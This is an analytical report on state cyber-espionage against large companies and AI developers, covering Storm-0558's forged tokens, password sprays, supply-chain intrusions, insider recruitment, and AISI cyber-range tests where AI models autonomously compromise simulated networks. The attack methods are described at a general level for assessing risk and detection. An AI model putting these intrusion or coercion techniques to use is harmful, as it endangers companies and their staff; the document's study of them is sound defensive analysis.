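Google said the attack came from China but did not accuse the Chinese government. Villeneuve (2010) called the government's role unclear in *Google's New Approach*, a post for the Citizen Lab research group. Google found that the hackers had also targeted at least 20 other large companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) later put the count at over two dozen, including Yahoo, Adobe and Morgan Stanley. Only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly attributed the attack to China.

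The group behind the attack, now known as Operation Aurora, was especially interested in login systems. It looked for their source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their cryptographic keys. Google's analysts have since linked this group to the hackers who used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023.

### A key to other people's mailboxes

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the service gives their browser a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. The mail server accepts the token because the signature is valid. Anyone who steals the key can sign their own tokens and get in without a password.

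In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents, published a detailed account of the attack. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work on the email systems of companies and governments too. The hackers read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks they could have taken much more but held back to avoid detection.

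The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the first known access. Its analysts had written their own alert using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. The standard logs went back only 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before 15 May, the date Microsoft published.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key but had not confirmed any of them nine months later. In September 2023 it told customers that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024.

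Storm-0558 had also been inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, using the account of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected, although it has no direct evidence. If Microsoft is right, the hackers may have held the key for almost two years before anyone saw them use it.

The Board concluded that the attack was preventable. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process contributed to a major outage. It had not yet automated the work. Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. The attack is good evidence of what a state can do to a very important company, but Microsoft's missing protections make it weaker evidence about well-defended companies.

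### An old test account

Microsoft (2024) disclosed a second state intrusion on 19 January 2024, while the Board was still investigating the first. It blamed Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government has identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In late November 2023, the hackers had used a password spray, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, to get into an old test account whose permissions still gave access to corporate email.

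Midnight Blizzard took messages from Microsoft's senior executives and its security and legal staff. At first, the group was looking for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, six or seven weeks after it began, and said it had no evidence that the group had reached customers' systems, source code or AI systems.

In a second post in March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen email to enter some of its source code repositories and internal systems, so its earlier assurance about source code no longer held. Some of the stolen emails contained passwords or similar secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was contacting those customers as it found the secrets. It still had no evidence that the hackers had broken into the systems it hosts for customers. Microsoft did not mention AI systems.

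Early estimates of the damage from the key theft were also too low. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department that the hackers had taken the department's data on 21 June 2023, but logs later showed access from 6 June. British authorities first heard of three affected accounts and later learned of more. The damage a company reports in the first week of an incident is best treated as a minimum.

### Getting in through a supplier

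Midnight Blizzard also carried out the SolarWinds attack of 2020. The hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software. The updates went out from March, and customers installed them. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the attack in December.

About 18,000 customer organisations received the malicious update, but the hackers followed up on very few of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had broken into, or about 0.6 per cent of those that received the update. The trade news site Security Affairs reports that more than 18,000 organisations were hit, which roughly matches the number that received the update.

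Readers could make the same mistake with the reporting of an attack on ConnectWise, an American IT services company, in October 2026. Kapko (2026) quoted Microsoft in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* as saying that the hackers used an AI tool to "reach more than 2,250 tenants", meaning customers' separate cloud environments. Microsoft clarified that this was the number the hackers had tried to enter, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*.

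Hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0940 stole the credentials that ConnectWise's backup service used to connect to its customers' Microsoft accounts. The customers had already approved those connections, so the hackers did not have to trick anyone into logging in. Most of the attempts failed, but the hackers gained high-level access at many organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *IT firm ConnectWise hit by China-linked hackers in targeted global attack*. In several cases this took less than three hours.

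The same hackers, who gained access with a supplier's stolen credentials, also tried guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports over 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones.

ConnectWise shut down the affected connections and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the stored backups. But its chief executive, Manny Rivelo, warned that shutting down the connections would not remove access the hackers had already set up inside customers' systems. Each customer had to look for that separately, so the total damage may take a long time to establish. Microsoft noted that access did not necessarily mean the hackers had stolen data.

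### Telephone networks

Someone who controls a telephone company's equipment can watch many people without breaking into their phones. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from agencies in 13 countries, describes hackers who have been doing this around the world since at least 2021. Their activity overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. They broke into the large routers that carry telecom traffic, changed the settings so they could return, and used trusted connections between companies to move into other networks. The agencies warned that data stolen from telecoms, hotels and transport companies could let Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements.

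The hackers had "considerable success" exploiting publicly known flaws, one of them dating from 2018, and the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. This supports the view that routine patching should come first. But the agencies also said they lacked critical information about how the hackers first got into networks, so the hackers may have used zero-days that nobody noticed.

According to NBC Palm Springs' *US Says Chinese Cyber Spies Targeted Hospitals, Agencies and Military* (2026), officials and the largest American phone companies spent months in 2024 removing Chinese hackers from telecom networks. Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice-president, were among the targets.

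The US government had been told about weaknesses in the networks. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government was warned of a "perilous" situation four years earlier, which would be around 2022. The worldwide campaign had already begun by then, according to the agencies' dates. The warning came from a report that the US cyber agency withheld, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

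A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one company's network appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This is weak evidence that the company took part in the hacking, because internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners have nothing to do with it.

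Volt Typhoon, another group linked to China, seems to want access it can use later more than information. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) describes how the group reached hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through a constantly changing set of hacked devices. Researchers at the American network company Lumen found that the group had exploited at least four zero-days, mostly in software that administrators use to manage many systems at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network*. Prompt patching would not have stopped those attacks at first, because no patches existed yet.

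### What the hackers left with

| Case | Way in | Time undetected | What they took | Attribution | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Phishing, according to RAND | Unknown | Intellectual property; limited details of two Gmail accounts | Google blamed hackers in China, but not the government | Redesigned its login systems and internal network |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Malicious software update | About nine months | Government email; FireEye's hacking tools | The US government formally blamed Russia's SVR | SolarWinds changed how it builds software |
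| Microsoft key, 2023 | Stolen key and a software flaw; nobody knows how they got the key | At least a month | Mail from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Microsoft and US agencies judged the group to be linked to China | Replaced keys, fixed the flaw and began a company-wide security programme |
| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Guessed password on a test account | Six or seven weeks | Executives' email and customers' secrets; some access to source code | Microsoft blamed a Russian state group without qualification | Began applying current standards to old systems |
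| Salt Typhoon, since at least 2021 | Known router flaws; first entry often unclear | Possibly years | Telecom data useful for tracking people | Agencies of 13 countries blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers | Phone companies spent months removing them |
| Volt Typhoon's hidden network, since about 2023 | Hacked devices and at least four zero-days | Varies by victim; Lumen first saw the network in late 2023 | Lasting access, perhaps for sabotage | Lumen linked it to a known Chinese group | Lumen notified hundreds of victims |
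| ConnectWise, 2026 | A supplier's stolen credentials | Unknown | High-level access at many customers; the amount of data is unclear | Microsoft and ConnectWise blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state | Shut down connections and restored the service in stages |

A customer discovered the intrusion in two of these cases. Google and Microsoft each found one intrusion themselves, so large companies sometimes detect state hackers, but usually after the hackers have had access for weeks.

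Most of the data that state groups are known to have taken was small in size. The State Department's 60,000 emails would total 6 gigabytes if they averaged 100 kilobytes each, and keys and passwords take up even less space. A one-terabyte model would be more than 160 times as large as those emails. These cases are therefore good precedents for the theft of a developer's messages, code or training methods, but they do not show that a state could copy a frontier model's weights unnoticed. A small theft can still lead to a larger one, as when Midnight Blizzard used stolen email to reach source code.

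Microsoft suffered three known state intrusions between April 2021 and January 2024, or about one a year. This rate is a minimum for Microsoft and can't be assumed to be typical of other companies. Microsoft has over a billion customers and attracts unusual attention from spies, while a smaller company might be easier to break into and less likely to notice an intrusion.

### What Google and Microsoft changed

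Many companies used to trust anyone already on the office network, so a hacker who took over one employee's computer could move from system to system with few further checks. After Aurora, Google adopted zero trust, an approach in which each request to open a file or program has to pass checks on the user and the device, even if it comes from inside the company. Google also gave staff physical security keys for logging in, which are much harder to phish than passwords.

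Google also changed its tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google now records most tokens in a database when it issues them, and checks the database when someone presents one. A forged token fails this check even if its signature is valid, because Google never issued it. Microsoft's email service had no such record in 2023, and accepted the forged tokens. The method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, and by itself it would not stop a thief who copied a genuine token, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft in 2021.

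Amazon and Oracle also designed their login systems to resist this kind of attack. The Board found that the other major cloud providers had all responded to the threat that Aurora revealed, but that Microsoft had not done enough to redesign its older systems.

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months after disclosing the attack on government email. Midnight Blizzard broke into the company's systems later that month. Microsoft then said it would immediately apply its current security standards to old systems, even where this disrupted its business. In September 2024 it said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative, a figure that is Microsoft's own and adds up part-time work. The number of old accounts and keys a hacker could still use would be a better test of the initiative than the amount of work put into it.

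Outside pressure probably contributed too. The Board's inquiry began in August 2023, and its report called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had substantially improved. Joyce, who served on the Board, wrote afterwards in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to fix old systems.

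A company's efforts to improve security can fade. Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in 2002 to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board found 22 years later that the company had drifted away from this principle. Microsoft stopped replacing its old signing keys by hand because the work had caused an outage that customers noticed at once, while leaving the keys in place had no visible effect until an attacker used one.

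### What the public record leaves out

The public record contains only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, so it favours the clumsier ones. Storm-0558 had used better-hidden networks before, but Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption forced it to use simpler ones in 2023, which were easier to identify. A group that had kept its better-hidden networks might not appear in the table.

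Disclosure also depends on what victims and governments want. Most of the companies that Aurora hit did not disclose the attack publicly as Google did, and American officials usually keep their assessments of espionage damage private. The public knows as much as it does about the stolen Microsoft key because the Board could question the company and publish what it learned. The US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

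Most public attributions come from Western governments and companies, which have good access to Western networks and reasons to look for Chinese and Russian hackers. The table lists no American operations, although American spy agencies have reportedly run hundreds. China routinely denies accusations of hacking and makes its own against American spy agencies. The table is therefore a poor basis for comparing how much each country spies, even if every attribution in it is correct.

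Hackers also hide where they are working from. In August 2026 the US government seized internet domains belonging to a 17-employee company in Nanjing. According to *FBI Seizes Chinese Hacker Platforms That Targeted NASA And The Senate* (Leong, 2026), the company's tools infected cameras and routers near a target and sent the attack through them so that it looked like local traffic. Both the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security were customers. When two services share a contractor, investigators who identify its tools may still not know which service ordered the attack.

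Public reports can exaggerate individual attacks. NBC Palm Springs reported that, according to American officials, the campaign had "compromised" numerous agencies, including NASA and the Senate. But the incidents Leong describes include an attempt on NASA's remote-access system and low-level scans of the Senate. A scan looks for weaknesses and may find none. The public record can also miss many intrusions completely.

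### How to find the true rate

Comparing two independent lists of victims would give a first estimate of the total number. One list could come from a server used by the hackers. The State Department discovered one of its compromised accounts by examining a server that the hackers had rented. Suppose companies' investigators identify 40 victims of a campaign, and police then seize a server that lists 30. If 12 names appear on both lists, the companies had found 40 per cent of the victims on the server. If they had also found 40 per cent of all victims, the total is about 100. This estimate would probably be too low, because victims whom the hackers took special care to hide are likely to be missing from both lists.

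A better method would be to search companies that have no reason to think anyone has broken in. One team could plant harmless traces of an intrusion in 100 companies chosen at random, and an outside team could then search them. If the searchers found real hackers in six companies but only half of the planted traces, the true number of hacked companies would be about 12. With so few discoveries, the true number could easily be half or double that, and real spies may hide their traces better than the first team did. There are only a handful of large cloud providers, so a team could search all of them every year.

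Searches for intruders depend on records that companies often don't keep. Microsoft could not tell how or when its signing key was stolen because it no longer had the necessary logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping such logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. It also wanted American cloud providers to tell the government about every suspected state attack on their systems, even when no law requires it. The government could publish the number of confirmed intrusions and failed attempts each year, and how long each intruder went unnoticed, without naming the victims.

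## What is known of espionage against AI developers

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The public record of espionage against AI developers consists of a few smaller cases, most of which came to light in 2026. There is often good evidence of what happened, but much less evidence that a government was responsible.

The last column of the table grades the public evidence that a government was involved: proven in court, asserted by a government, asserted by the company, suspected, or not shown. A state may have been involved even where the grade is low. The table includes Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces and businesses, and Nvidia, which designs AI chips, because a spy might expect to learn about AI from either company.

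| Case | Method | Known loss | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Break-in to an internal discussion forum | Details of its technology | None shown |
| OpenAI staff, 2024 | Phishing emails | None | Asserted by the company, which linked the group to China |
| Google, 2022–23 | An engineer copied files | Over 2,000 pages about AI computers | Asserted by the US government, but a judge found the evidence insufficient |
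| OpenAI meeting room, 2026 | Hidden recorder | None confirmed | Suspected (Saudi Arabia) |
| Palantir, 2026 | Watching and following staff | Photographs of laptop screens | Asserted by the US government (Russia) |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Relationship with the chief executive | None confirmed | Suspected (China) |
| Anthropic applicants, disclosed in 2026 | False identities | None confirmed | None shown |

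### Two early cases at OpenAI

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, and had stolen details of the company's technology in early 2023. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff about the theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but outsiders can't check this.

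OpenAI disclosed the second case itself, in October 2024. A group known as SweetSpecter had emailed employees while posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The attached file would have given the hackers control of the reader's computer. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages before they reached anyone's work inbox. It thought the group was based in China, which does not by itself mean that the group worked for the Chinese government.

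### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding's case is the only one in the table that has gone through a full trial. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Such files could help a rival build the machines needed to train a model, but would not give it a trained model.

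While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China, which prosecutors said was meant to make it look as if he was at the office.

The US Department of Justice announced his indictment in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The evidence included his application to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China build world-class computing infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

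Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that no rational jury could be sure that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The timing of Ding's application to the Shanghai programme probably hurt the prosecution. He applied in late 2023, months after his last upload, so the application is weak evidence of what he intended while copying the files.

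The theft convictions remain, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes the targets as Ding's business network. A government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they don't provide the proof that the judge found missing.

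### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Five days later its security staff found a second recorder in an unattended bag that also held the wallet and identification of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces one count of intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

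Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that meetings in the room often covered research, planned products and dealings with the government. OpenAI believes the recorder had been there for about two days. It has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data, but the recorder could still have captured conversations in the room.

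The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from prosecutors. A member of the Saudi royal family often exchanged messages with Alfozan and repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal family* (2026). Alfozan answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. After his arrest, his wife and child flew to Saudi Arabia on tickets a Saudi military official had paid for. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that investigators reported access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and searches about OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and the state AI company Humain.

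Alfozan may have been acting for himself, since he was considering a job on a rival project and could have profited from knowing OpenAI's plans. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They also said that more serious charges might follow. His lawyers denied that he planned to flee and said he was applying for American citizenship. As of 20 October, he had not entered a plea, and prosecutors had not taken the case to a grand jury.

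In August 2022, American prosecutors convinced a jury that Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, had spied for Saudi officials. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, he and a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, gave the officials private information about Twitter users, including dissidents. Alzabarah left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. This precedent makes the suspicion about OpenAI more plausible, but it is not evidence against Alfozan.

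### Palantir and Nvidia

The Financial Times report of 24 November covered state espionage against the biggest technology companies. Constantin (2026) summarised it in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* and named the Palantir case, the Nvidia case and the OpenAI recorder as the reasons for Silicon Valley's new concern.

A grand jury has indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian, for acting as a foreign agent against a company that unnamed sources identify as Palantir. Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence* (2026) describes the FBI's account. D'iu said he was recruited through Telegram, and a facilitator helped him cross the border from Mexico. He allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in a café near the company's office in Palo Alto. His handlers told him to leave his own laptop near the office so that they could connect to it remotely and try to collect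 data from people nearby. In September he followed an employee's car for almost 50 kilometres.

The federal prosecutor in San Francisco called this a "state-sponsored operation" to punish Palantir for helping Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. An FBI official said the Russian government had recruited, directed and paid D'iu, according to Hindustan Times' *Russian man accused of spying targeted workers of Palantir*. The published evidence is weaker than these claims. It includes D'iu's handlers telling him he was working for "the Motherland", which they could have said whether or not it was true. A person familiar with Palantir's thinking said the attempted breach had failed.

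Head Topics' *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO amid affair scandal and spy allegations* reports that Huang resigned in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips. According to the article, American intelligence officials suspect that she was working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. RadarOnline's tabloid article *Billionaire Meltdown* (2026) acknowledges that Reuters could not verify the suspicion.

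*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy* (Myers and Moran, 2026) reports that the woman's alleged task was to gather intelligence and to encourage Nvidia to make its most advanced chips available to China. If the allegation is true, China may have gained more from influencing a decision about chip sales than from learning any technical secret. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that secrets had been compromised, but it said this on the day it announced its inquiry, before outside lawyers had investigated.

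### Recruiting, pressuring and planting staff

A state that wants a developer's secrets can recruit an employee, force one to cooperate, or get its own agent hired. It can also listen to people who don't know they are being spied on. None of these methods requires breaking into a computer, although an insider may later help someone do that.

Recruitment for espionage can look like an ordinary job offer. A rival may legally invite an engineer to join its project, and the engineer may legally take his general skills with him. He commits espionage if he copies documents or reveals confidential methods for a foreign government, which may happen months after the first message. A developer could ask staff to report offers that come with questions about unpublished work. Treating every foreign job offer as an attack would mean accusing many innocent people.

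Coercing an employee requires finding something they fear losing. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals Chilling Alleged Russian Spy Plot Targeting Palantir Staff*, D'iu's notebook contained profiles of Palantir staff that listed their relatives, work histories and perceived strengths and weaknesses. Prosecutors have not said that anyone used the profiles for blackmail, but they contain what a blackmailer would need. Employees with parents in an authoritarian country are especially exposed, because its government can threaten the parents without sending anyone abroad. Employees are more likely to report such a threat if they don't expect to lose their jobs for it.

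Anthropic has disclosed what may have been attempts to plant staff. According to Constantin, the company said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and would probably do so again. Public accounts don't specify how many there were, whether the company hired any of them, or who, if anyone, sent them. They may have been spies, or they may have wanted a high salary and been unable to pass a background check under their real names.

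In the same filing, Anthropic warns that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data. It describes this as a possibility, whereas it says the false applicants have already happened. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that companies going public commonly list many risks, so such a warning is weak evidence that the danger is likely.

### Why these methods suit ideas better than weights

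An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 54 kilobytes of text. That can be enough to explain a new training method and which alternatives failed. Knowing what failed saves a rival from paying for the same experiments. Nobody could pass on the weights of a trillion-parameter model this way, because reading them aloud at one number a second would take almost 32,000 years.

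Documents are nearly as easy to steal as information shared in conversation. At 3 kilobytes of text per page, the 2,000 pages Ding took would total 6 megabytes. Drawings would make the files larger, but they would still be a tiny fraction of the size of a model.

A spy who attends a meeting and asks good questions looks like a keen colleague, but an insider who helps copy the weights has to do something unusual that may leave a record.

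In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice*. He gave no example, and Anthropic was asking for government help with security at the time, so his remark is best treated as the suspicion of someone who was well informed but had an interest in the matter.

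### What the silence about stolen weights is worth

The lack of a confirmed theft is some evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The strength of that evidence depends on how often developers would detect a theft and how often the public would then hear about it. Nobody knows either rate, so all the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights in the past three years. Suppose also that developers would detect 40 per cent of such thefts, and that the public would hear about half of those detected, through an announcement or a leak. The public would then hear about 20 per cent of all such thefts.

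Of 1,000 possible histories that fit these assumptions, 200 include a theft, and the public hears nothing about it in 160 of those. False reports aside, the public also hears nothing in the 800 histories without a theft. That makes 960 histories in which the public hears nothing, and 160 of them, or about 17 per cent, include a theft. Three years without a confirmed case therefore lower the estimated probability of a theft only from 20 to about 17 per cent.

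If *p* is the starting probability of espionage, *d* the detection rate and *r* the disclosure rate, the probability of espionage when none has been disclosed is *p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*). Better detection or fuller disclosure lowers this probability.

| Invented detection rate | Invented disclosure rate | Chance of a theft after silence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 17% |
| 40% | 100% | 13% |
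| 90% | 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 100% | 2% |

In this calculation, an absence of news never raises the probability, so it is no reason to suspect a cover-up. With the rates in the first row, a starting probability of 2 per cent falls to about 1.6 per cent.

The lack of public reports is even weaker evidence that training methods have not been stolen, because their theft leaves fewer traces. In another example with invented figures, if the starting probability of theft is 50 per cent, 10 per cent of thefts are detected and 30 per cent of those detected are disclosed, the probability of theft when none has been disclosed is still 49 per cent.

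The known cases suggest that neither the real detection rate nor the real disclosure rate is close to 100 per cent. 24 Chasa notes that Anthropic's monitoring caught only part of the start-up Cathedral's test before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic may monitor its weights much better, however. OpenAI kept the forum break-in from the public for over a year. A government that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might also keep quiet to protect its source.

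There is also good reason to doubt that Chinese companies had Claude's current weights in the summer of 2026. They were still copying Claude's answers through thousands of accounts, which would have been a strange use of money if they had the weights. This is a weaker reason to doubt that an intelligence service had them, since a service might keep a stolen model for its own hacking and not share it with companies.

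Anthropic delayed a training run because it wanted stronger safeguards against the theft of model weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The delay is not evidence of a theft, since the company could want those safeguards without having lost anything.

### What would settle the matter

A duty to report incidents to a government body would raise the disclosure rate if it covered thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore never have to report that a state had copied its model and used it for espionage. A policy framework Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical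 safety incident.

Such a duty should also cover stolen training methods, hidden recorders and applicants with false identities. A company learns little from rejecting one false applicant, but a government body that sees the same photograph or bank account in applications to three developers may have found an organised operation. Reports could remain confidential during an investigation. Any published totals should separate cases with good evidence of a state's involvement from the rest.

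Reporting would cover only the thefts that someone had noticed, so someone also has to measure the detection rate. An outside team could try to copy a dummy file as large as a real model, sometimes over the network and sometimes with help from an employee playing the insider. A developer that caught 18 of 20 attempts would have some reason to think it would notice a real one. A patient spy would probably evade detection more often than the testers, so the true detection rate would be lower.

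A stolen model would be easier to identify than a stolen idea. If investigators found a file on a foreign government's server, the developer could compare it with its own weights, and billions of matching numbers would leave almost no doubt of copying. Two research teams can discover the same training method independently, so a rival's use of it is much weaker evidence of theft. To trace a leak, a developer could give each small group of researchers a document with a different harmless error and watch for those errors in a rival's work.

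## How much AI models add to a state's attack

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first AI model to take over a particular simulated company network from beginning to end, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Tests like this measure what a model can do on its own once someone directs it at a network, but not how much a state gains from using it, because intelligence agencies already employ people who can break into company networks. Records of real attacks are better evidence of that gain, but most are held by companies whose products the hackers used, and nobody has repeated the attacks without AI for comparison.

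### What the cyber ranges show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the network in the April test "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

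A small gain in reliability at each step can double how often a model finishes all 32 steps. If the steps were independent and a model had one try at each, it would have to get each step right about 96.3 per cent of the time to finish 30 per cent of its attempts, and about 98.4 per cent of the time to finish 60 per cent. Real models can retry a failed step, so they can finish as many attempts with a lower success rate per try.

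In May a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in three. With so few attempts, the newer Mythos's lead over the older version could be due to chance. If the two were equally good, a lead at least that large would still occur nearly one time in five. AISI's second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of progress. The older version could not complete it, but the newer one did in three of ten attempts.

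AISI also gives models shorter exercises that each test a narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. It uses the results to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but for a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 50. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

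These figures are rough. AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell from these tasks how much longer a task it could handle. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process, so the results are comparable but understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On either of the two newer estimates, the length of hacking task that models can handle doubles at least twice a year.

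### A network with no planted way in

AISI built a route to compromise into The Last Ones, so a model only had to find it. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

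GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in twenty.

| Published | Range | Model | Result |
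|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Industrial range | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

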